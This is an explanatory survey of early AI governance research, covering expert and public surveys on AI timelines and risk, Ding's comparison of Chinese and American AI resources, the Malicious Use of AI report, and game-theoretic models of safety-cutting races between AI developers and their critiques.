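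Dafoe saw a case for keeping research secret. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leader should arguably keep its abilities from spreading. But secrecy can lead rivals to conclude that a technology is strategic, and so start the race it was meant to prevent. He left open how likely state control was, which legal powers a government could use, and how companies and their researchers would respond. His conditions suggest what to watch for, but he gave no threshold at which a state would act.

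Governments have since adopted some of the language of security. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that "security" usually implies an adversary, whereas "safety" covers harm in general, and warns that the change might narrow the institute's focus. The renaming is a mild form of securitisation, far short of a government takeover of research. In late 2026 private companies still build the strongest models and keep many of their methods secret, so much of the closing that Dafoe foresaw has happened for commercial reasons, without a government order.

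### The ideal, and the limits of the agenda

One cluster of questions concerned what countries and companies should build if they could cooperate. Dafoe admitted that this cluster was the least developed, both in the agenda and in the field. He saw a tension between security and autonomy. Stopping dangerous projects might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of every project and the power to shut it down. A dictator could seize such a system, or a majority could use it to oppress everyone else. Countries already limit these dangers with elections, independent courts, protected rights and federalism, so Dafoe wanted the field to recruit political scientists instead of trying to "reinvent good governance".

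He also saw a reason to begin early, which was that people may be more willing to agree to share the wealth from advanced AI before they know who will get rich from it. Once the winners are known, they will have more to lose by sharing. A simple and attractive picture of the benefits might also persuade rivals that fighting over shares is foolish if it puts all of the benefits at risk.

In the preface, Dafoe explained that he wrote more about risks than benefits because risks more often require early action and markets are less likely to deal with them. He focused on extreme risks over moderate ones because he was addressing people who gave priority to extreme stakes, and he did not mean that such risks were probable. He acknowledged that the agenda was not pared down and could feel like a "firehose" of questions. It was also incomplete, since a single sentence might stand for a large body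 of thought and some topics lay outside his expertise. A reader on LessWrong noticed that most sections were just lists of questions.

Dafoe also chose not to rank the work. He told Wiblin and Harris that nobody was sure enough which problems were central, so people should look for ones that suited their skills and interests. By then he thought the field had enough well-defined questions for ordinary economists, historians and political scientists to start on, which made him more optimistic than Flynn had been a few months earlier. His simplest advice in the agenda was to choose the questions "that most grab you" and "start furiously working". That may suit a large discipline, where someone will probably take up each important question, but GovAI had five full-time researchers at the end of 2018 and the agenda had nine numbered areas.

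## What did the first surveys and country studies measure?

Some of the agenda's questions already had partial answers when it came out in August 2018. Dafoe and his colleagues had asked machine-learning researchers when they expected AI to outperform people, and had just polled the American public. Jeffrey Ding of FHI had compared China's AI resources with America's. A group of 26 authors had described how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Enough time has passed to check some of what they wrote.

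### When would AI outperform people?

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked AI researchers this question in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted all 1,634 researchers in their sample, who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They offered a financial reward for about 12 minutes' work and did not mention the subject in the invitation. They received 352 responses (21%) in May and June 2016.

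An earlier survey had asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues set a higher threshold, defining high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

Some respondents named the years by which they thought the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% in 2025, nine years after the survey, and 50% in 2061, 45 years after it.

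The 2061 date comes from an average, so it is compatible with wide disagreement among researchers. Suppose half of a group is sure that such machines will exist within 20 years and the other half is sure that they won't exist for 100. The average probability then stays at 50% for 80 years, and one person who changes sides can move the headline date by decades. Real opinions varied more smoothly, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement.

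Respondents with first degrees from Asian universities gave a 50% chance within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North American universities gave the same chance within 74 years. Many graduates of the Asian universities had since moved abroad, so where people worked does not fully explain the difference.

#### Tasks and jobs

Grace and colleagues asked some of the respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast reached a 50% chance after 122 years, 77 years later than for tasks.

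The two answers are hard to reconcile because a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023 with different colleagues and found a similar gap each time. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they described two differences between the questions. Before answering, people given the jobs version had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking of one very difficult job may make full automation seem further away. The second difference is that only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

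The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who named years themselves gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at 34 years. The gap suggests that the researchers did not have firm views about the date.

#### Good and bad outcomes

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how high-level machine intelligence would affect humanity in the long run. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. These figures add up to only 80% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.

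Most respondents thought Bostrom's fast transition was unlikely. They gave a median 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching the human level. Forecasters still disagree about sudden acceleration. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record.

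In the 2016 survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted it to have a lower one. After reading an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, 70% agreed that he had identified at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Ten years later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Because the questions differed, comparing the surveys cannot show how much opinion changed. Few people were asking researchers about a halt in 2016.

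#### Who answered?

Four in five of the invited researchers did not reply, and those most interested in the future of AI may have been the most likely to respond. Grace and colleagues compared public information on 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. They described the differences as small, but the non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528, against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years, against 8.6). These differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence.

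People worried about extinction might also have been more eager to take part. Grace replies to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from 2023. That year, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

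This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5% figure. It also makes the figure less informative, since someone who has barely considered human extinction may write "5%" just to mean "unlikely". The survey is more useful for showing that at least half of the researchers were unwilling to call a catastrophe practically impossible. Grace notes that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about it, and the survey showed this was wrong.

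#### Later rounds

The forecast date for tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next year. The date for jobs became 28 years later over the first period and 48 years earlier over the second. The table uses the dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which puts the 2016 forecast for jobs about two years earlier than the original paper did.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
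|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but researchers from the new venues held similar views, so the wider sample does not explain the change. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of them still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in 2025 that the results were "coming soon".

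#### How good were the forecasts?

In 2016 the researchers also forecast when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. At least 24 researchers considered each milestone, and they expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years. Several of these forecasts can now be checked.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Late: researchers in 2023 still treated it as a future achievement |
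| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | Early: language models could do this by 2022 |
| Write a history essay that would get high marks at school | 2026 | Early: chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest | 2050 | Decades early |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2059 | Decades early |

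The researchers were too optimistic about robots and far too pessimistic about mathematics. They expected a machine to fold shirts almost 30 years before one could match the best students in a mathematics contest. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that AI systems outperform people on competition-level mathematics. AI systems have since solved famous open problems. Strictly, the theorem milestone requires a system to do such work routinely and to come up with the theorems it proves, but the forecast was still wrong by about three decades.

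Grace and her colleagues compared forecasts for 18 individual tasks across the surveys and found that 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, even though the forecast for all tasks together moved earlier. This may be partly because they kept asking about tasks even if AI could already do them, and a respondent can't easily answer "how many years from now?" with a date in the past.

More recent forecasts have had mixed results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts how AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

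In contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for several tests of AI research skills in 2025 was mostly right. Half of those forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not a cross-section of the field. Extending a recent trend by a year is also much easier than judging how hard a task will prove over several decades. Dafoe had warned in a footnote to the agenda that the 2016 dates were not especially reliable, because the respondents were experts in AI, not forecasting. The checks support this warning and suggest that governments should prepare for large errors in either direction.

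### What did Americans want?

Voters influence what governments do, so the public's opinions mattered as well as those of the researchers, who knew the technology. In 2018 nobody had studied public opinion about AI in much detail. That June, the Center for the Governance of AI surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019.

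After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it, with the rest neutral or unsure. Support was strongest among people likely to do well out of new technology:

| Group | Supported developing AI |
|---|---|
| College graduates | 57% |
| People with no education beyond high school | 29% |
| Household income over $100,000 | 59% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 33% |
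| Programming or computer science experience | 58% |
| No such experience | 31% |
| Men | 47% |
| Women | 35% |

These gaps remained when Zhang and Dafoe controlled for people's other characteristics. A company that listened only to its own engineers would therefore overestimate how welcome its work was.

Respondents agreed much more about the need for supervision, and 82% thought that people should carefully manage robots or AI. But probably almost no one would argue for careless management, so the figure shows little about which rules people would accept. In a later report for the Brookings Institution, Zhang examined police use of facial recognition, social media algorithms, and lethal autonomous weapons. According to GovAI, Zhang found no public agreement on how to regulate them.

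Zhang and Dafoe also presented respondents with 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. Respondents considered all of them important, and gave the highest combined ratings for importance and likelihood to surveillance that violates civil liberties, fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks, and threats to data privacy. These four problems were already in the news, and none required superintelligence.

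Half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and 49% had as much in the US military. Confidence was lower in technology companies other than Facebook, lower still in the federal and state governments and the United Nations, and lowest in Facebook. Most Americans wanted AI to be carefully managed, but had less confidence in the governments that could enforce this than in many of the companies that would have to comply. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a separate conference paper by Zhang and Dafoe, focused on this question of trust.

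In one experiment, Zhang and Dafoe told some people about the risks of an arms race between America and China, which slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. A nationalist message had no effect, and neither did a warning that AI might threaten humanity. A single paragraph in an online survey is a weak test of persuasion, but the result did not support the hope that talk of extinction would quickly win over the public.

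Americans expected powerful AI much sooner than the researchers did. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person by 2028. This was an easier standard than beating every worker at every task, which accounts for some of the difference. Respondents were also more pessimistic, with 34% expecting such machines to be harmful on balance and 26% expecting them to be beneficial. The 34% includes the 12% who chose "extremely bad", possibly including human extinction. That 12% is a share of respondents, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% chance that the median researcher gave to such an outcome.

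This forecast is probably the weakest part of the survey, since many respondents had only just encountered the idea. A later poll suggests that people give more cautious answers about work they know. For *The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic's staff. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected the discovery and over half expected AI to be able to do most of their jobs. The questions differ from those of 2018, so the results don't show a trend. But the contrast resembles the one between tasks and jobs in the researchers' survey, as people seem to find full automation less likely when they picture a particular job.

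Zhang and Dafoe (2019) described their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive" and recommended caution. They also published the report's data and code, so others can check the analysis or repeat the questions.

### How far ahead was China?

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many Western commentators concluded that an authoritarian government was directing its whole economy towards a single goal and was already winning. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) tested this account against Chinese policy documents, many of which Ding translated himself, and against data on the resources of China and the United States.

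To measure those resources, Ding built an "AI Potential Index". He chose four drivers of AI progress: hardware, data, research and a commercial AI sector. For each driver, he found one or more measures of a country's share of the world total. He averaged the measures within each driver and then averaged the four results, so a country in complete control of AI would score 100.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
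|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of the chip market; funding for makers of one kind of chip used in AI | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; startup funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China had about half of America's potential by this measure and led only in data. Ding told Axios that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was "overblown". The article's headline, *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), slightly overstated the finding, because the index measures the resources a country has for developing AI, not how good its AI is.

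Some people thought that data outweighed everything else. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese technology company Baidu, argued that China's data would put it in the best position to exploit AI. The index makes it possible to calculate how important data would have to be. If *w* is the weight of data and each of the other drivers has a weight of 1, the countries draw level when:

20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

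The solution is about 5.2, so Ding was correct that data would have to be "over four times" as important as each of the other drivers, but that wording understates how heavily the calculation counts against Lu. However, the number of phone users is a crude substitute for data because it does not reflect how much data each person produces, how good the data is or which companies can use it.

The result also depends on which measures go into the index. China received 6.6% of the world's investment in AI companies between 2012 and 2016, but 48% of the funding for AI startups in 2017, more than the American share of 38%. If startup funding in 2017 were the only measure of the commercial sector, China would score about 23 and the United States about 32, giving China about 70% of America's potential instead of half. Ding called the index a "first-cut" estimate and warned against taking the exact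 numbers seriously.

He had firmer evidence that China's AI development did not follow a single master plan. China had already named AI as a priority in a five-year plan in 2016, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published its AI plan. Ministries, local governments, universities and private companies were pursuing their own interests. A negotiator who assumes that China has a single decision-maker may overlook the companies and local officials who would have to carry out an agreement.

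Ding also disputed the belief that nobody in China discussed the ethics or safety of AI. A book from the research institute of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. But he acknowledged that Chinese institutions were almost absent from Western discussions. Only one of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference worked for a Chinese institution. Only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons were based at Chinese institutions, and all three were at the same university in Hong Kong.

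Ding's work reached policymakers quickly. In 2019 he gave evidence to the US Congress, and by the end of that year his newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI had over 6,000 subscribers. Researchers in the new field had to work out what rival governments wanted, and they could learn a lot with little effort by reading what Chinese officials and researchers had written.

The gap in performance is now small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503, and the best from the Chinese company Alibaba had 1,449. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 54-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 58% of the time. This doesn't show that Ding was wrong in 2018, because Arena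 compares finished products, and a country can nearly match the leader's products with far fewer chips or much less money to run AI on a large scale.

### How might people misuse AI?

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met in Oxford for a workshop on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. At the time, work on the social effects of AI paid more attention to unintended harms, such as biased algorithms. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) combined the workshop's findings with a year of further research. Its 26 authors came from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI and several other organisations. The report covered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and it left out accidents and races between developers.

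Brundage and colleagues argued that a trained AI system can often do a task more cheaply than a person can, and can do it many more times with more computing power. Software also spreads easily, and an attacker who uses it can stay far from the victim. From these properties, they concluded that AI would make existing attacks more common, make new ones possible, and make many attacks more precise and harder to trace.

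Phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to obtain money or a password, shows how this works. A generic message costs almost nothing but rarely succeeds. A message tailored to one victim works better, but someone has to research the victim and write it. Suppose this takes $50 of labour and one message in 20 succeeds. Each success then costs $1,000. If AI cuts the cost of a message to five cents, each success costs $1. The criminal can then send tailored messages to people who weren't worth targeting before, and no longer has to speak their language.

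Brundage and colleagues sorted the threats into three areas and illustrated some of them with short stories:

- **Digital security.** An AI system studies the online profile of a woman who manages a security robot and finds that she likes model trains. She opens a brochure for a train set, which contains software that steals her password.
- **Physical security.** A terrorist hides a bomb in an ordinary cleaning robot, which joins the cleaning robots at a German ministry. It works normally for a while, then recognises the finance minister and explodes.
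- **Political security.** Governments analyse data on whole populations to find and suppress opponents, while propagandists produce targeted messages and fake videos.

The report made four broad recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should consider possible misuse when they choose what to work on, and warn people whom a harmful application might affect. The field should borrow good practices from computer security and other areas with more experience of dangerous knowledge. More kinds of experts should join the discussion. It also proposed topics for further study, including "red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does, and new norms for publishing risky research.

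Few people would object to these recommendations, partly because they include no specific tasks or deadlines for any particular official or company. The suggestions borrowed from computer security were more practical, and AI companies now routinely use red teams before they release a new model.

Many of the digital and political warnings have come true. Criminals use AI to write phishing messages and to imitate the voices of relatives or company executives. Fake images and videos have become common in election campaigns, and governments use facial recognition to track people. AI systems can also find and exploit software flaws with little human help, though they became good at this only after the five-year period that Brundage and colleagues considered. The physical threats have developed differently. Cheap drones have transformed warfare, but armies have used them far more than terrorists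 have, and no attack like the one with the cleaning robot is known to have happened.

Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities and wrote that their scenarios were not definitive predictions, so it would be too generous to call the list of threats an accurate forecast. Someone who lists dozens of possible attacks will probably be right about several. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had put dates on their milestones, so we can show that they were badly wrong about mathematics, but almost nothing could have shown that the list was wrong. It was more useful as a guide to what defenders should prepare for. It was also widely covered, in more than 50 outlets by GovAI's count.

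A list of attacks also cannot show whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A program that searches for flaws in software can help a thief break in or help the company repair the flaws first. Brundage and colleagues discussed which side would gain more in the long run but did not settle the question.

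## What did formal models add to the debates about races and conflict?

Researchers at FHI built two small mathematical models to show how rivals would react to one another, which surveys and lists of threats could not do. The first describes teams racing to build powerful AI, where a laboratory's best choice about safety depends on what its competitors do. The second describes attackers and defenders who both increase their efforts, where a hacker's success depends on which flaws the defenders have already fixed.

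### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report, set out the race model three years before AI governance had a name. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Bostrom also used the idea in *Superintelligence*.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

| Quantity | Meaning | Range |
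|---|---|---|
| Capability, *c* | How good the team is at building AI | 0 to µ |
| Safety, *s* | The chance that its AI causes no disaster, if the team wins | 0 to 1 |
| Enmity, *e* | How much the team minds a rival's success | 0 to 1 |

Chance determines a team's capability, *c*, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely, but the team chooses its own level of safety, *s*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 (whoever causes it), and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

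Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because its AI has an 80% chance of working and a rival's success is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.008. But the cut also makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same.

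Both teams stop cutting precautions at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from another small cut would equal the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's chance of building a successful AI has fallen to 25%, from 50% if both had taken full precautions. Neither has gained an advantage, because they made equal cuts and the more capable team still wins.

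If enmity falls to 0.5, winning instead of the rival is worth only half as much. Starting from full safety, a cut of 0.01 gains 0.005 and costs 0.005, so neither team has a reason to make one, and the risk of disaster is zero. For *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the general rule is:

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams make the race more dangerous here. With five teams and an enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team has only a 20% chance of winning, so it will probably never face the consequences of cutting safety, while doing so still improves its chances by as much as before.

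### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everybody's. For two teams with µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to try to compensate. When enmity is 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. Even the most capable team possible therefore takes no more care than a team that knows nothing, and every other team takes less.

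When every team's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind. Suppose their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.1, and the rival can beat that only by choosing a level below 0.3. The rival's AI would then have less than a 30% chance of working, so overtaking the leader would be worth less than 0.3 to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth 0.3, because the leader has a 60% chance of a success that the rival values at 0.5. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake the leader, but it would if the leader were any more careful. The leader's safety level thus equals its lead divided by enmity, up to 1, and a lead of 0.05 would allow a level of only 0.1. Dafoe later found it plausible that a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and this is one way that could happen.

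Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result in the report's abstract, where they write that the danger grows the more teams know. At an enmity of 0.5, finding out about the rival lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. They acknowledge such exceptions later in the report and conclude only that complete ignorance is always safest. They thought research groups were close to complete ignorance in 2013, because the groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They suggested that teams might sometimes do well to keep their knowledge secret, but warned that secrecy could prevent the trust needed for an agreement.

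Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut their safety here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### What the result depends on

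The race to the bottom follows largely from the scoring rule, in which Armstrong and colleagues assume that every bit of safety lowers a team's performance by an equal amount. If customers reward careful companies, as Brundage had suggested, safety may raise the score, removing the incentive to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the winner takes everything, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that all teams feel the same enmity. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and knows exactly how dangerous that choice is, and no government or treaty restrains it.

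None of the model's quantities has a unit, and nobody can look up the enmity between two laboratories or say whether µ is 0.5 or 5, so the 50% in the example is not a forecast. The model is useful for identifying which changes would help if its assumptions are roughly right. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, merging teams, and choosing lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

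Later writers have sometimes drawn conclusions that the 2013 model doesn't support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it while warning that people prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. This never happens in the model, because the most capable team always wins. The warning could still be right, but only if some teams are more reckless than others.

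### Later models of a race

*To regulate or not* (2019) replaced the single choice with a series of rounds, on the grounds that there were not yet enough data to study an AI race directly. Acting safely lowers a developer's payoff in each round, while careless developers move faster. If a project needs 60 steps and careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, they finish in 40 rounds instead of 60. A careless developer risks ruining only its own project.

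*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) kept the 2013 model and added a promise by the winner to share very large profits. This promise works like lower enmity, since a competitor that will receive part of the prize even if it loses has less to gain from taking risks to win.

Some newer work reverses the finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same danger. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is keeping to it. In the 2013 model, ignorance reduced the danger because there was no slower pace to agree on. Whether laboratories should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on whether they could reach an agreement, and neither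 model can show whether they could.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of game a race is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back, but only if it expects the other to hold back too. The numbers below are made up to show the difference, and higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

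| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This country races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This country holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Under these assumptions, they argued, racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology, so both the United States and its rival should prefer to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

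The distinction matters to diplomats because inspections that reassure each side are enough to solve a trust dilemma, while a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties or rewards. But both games can arise in the 2013 model. In the two-team example, a team with an enmity of 1 cuts its safety even if its rival takes full precautions, and a team with an enmity of 0.5 does not. The disagreement is therefore about how bad officials think losing would be and how much danger they see in winning.

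### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) watched people play a race instead of assuming they would calculate the best move. Participants played in pairs and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

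The more often a player chose "Unsafe", the higher the chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance could reach at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose "Unsafe" half the time would face a 30% risk.

The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. People in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and their willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices. This counts against the assumption that competitors weigh the odds precisely.

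The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose "Unsafe" if their opponent had done so in the previous round. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Because the researchers found these patterns after their predictions failed, the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on them.

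The experiment did not test the main claim of the 2013 model. Every pair was in a race, so the results cannot show whether racing makes people less careful than working alone. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, while a disaster in the 2013 model hurts everyone.

### Can talk of a race do harm?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, objected to describing AI development as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the dangers of that description as well as those of a real race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They asked how researchers should respond and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics.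 Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the formal argument well, as Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him for helpful discussions of their model.

The 2013 model treats enmity between teams as fixed, but a politician who says that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe may raise it. In the two-team example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from zero to 50%, with no change in the technology.

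Others made similar objections. In *Foreign Affairs*, three researchers connected to GovAI warned of "zero-sum thinking" about America and China. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, argued that the idea of an AI arms race misrepresented the risks and added new ones. A 2026 anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School warns that the idea of a race for supremacy may hide the political and economic realities that shape AI.

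Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied who promotes the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies spreading the idea through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk was China winning "global dominance". Companies that want fewer rules have an obvious reason to make this claim, though that does not make it false.

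The usual reply is that competition exists whether or not anyone mentions it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accepted this. They wrote that the language reflected real changes, such as the contest for a small pool of talented researchers and China's plan to lead the world. Dafoe gave a more general version of the reply in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he discussed critics who think that treating advanced AI as inevitable takes away citizens' power to imagine something else. He answered that people who want to shape history should not rely on "a naive model of what's possible". He said that new technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

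Dafoe's reply gives a good reason to study competition, but it does not justify every way of talking about it. A researcher can warn that a race would be dangerous without telling a government it must win. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey of Americans, a warning of this kind slightly reduced support for military spending on AI. Researchers could test the objection more directly by having people play the same game with and without the language of a race.

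### How the balance between attack and defence changes

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe took up a question that Brundage and colleagues had left open, whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. They had a manuscript in 2018 and published it the next year in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Political scientists had often expressed it as a fixed ratio. For example, if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

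In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out that using this ratio means assuming that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. They replaced it with a function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. A researcher can see how the balance scales by raising both investments together and checking whether the attacker's expected success rises or falls.

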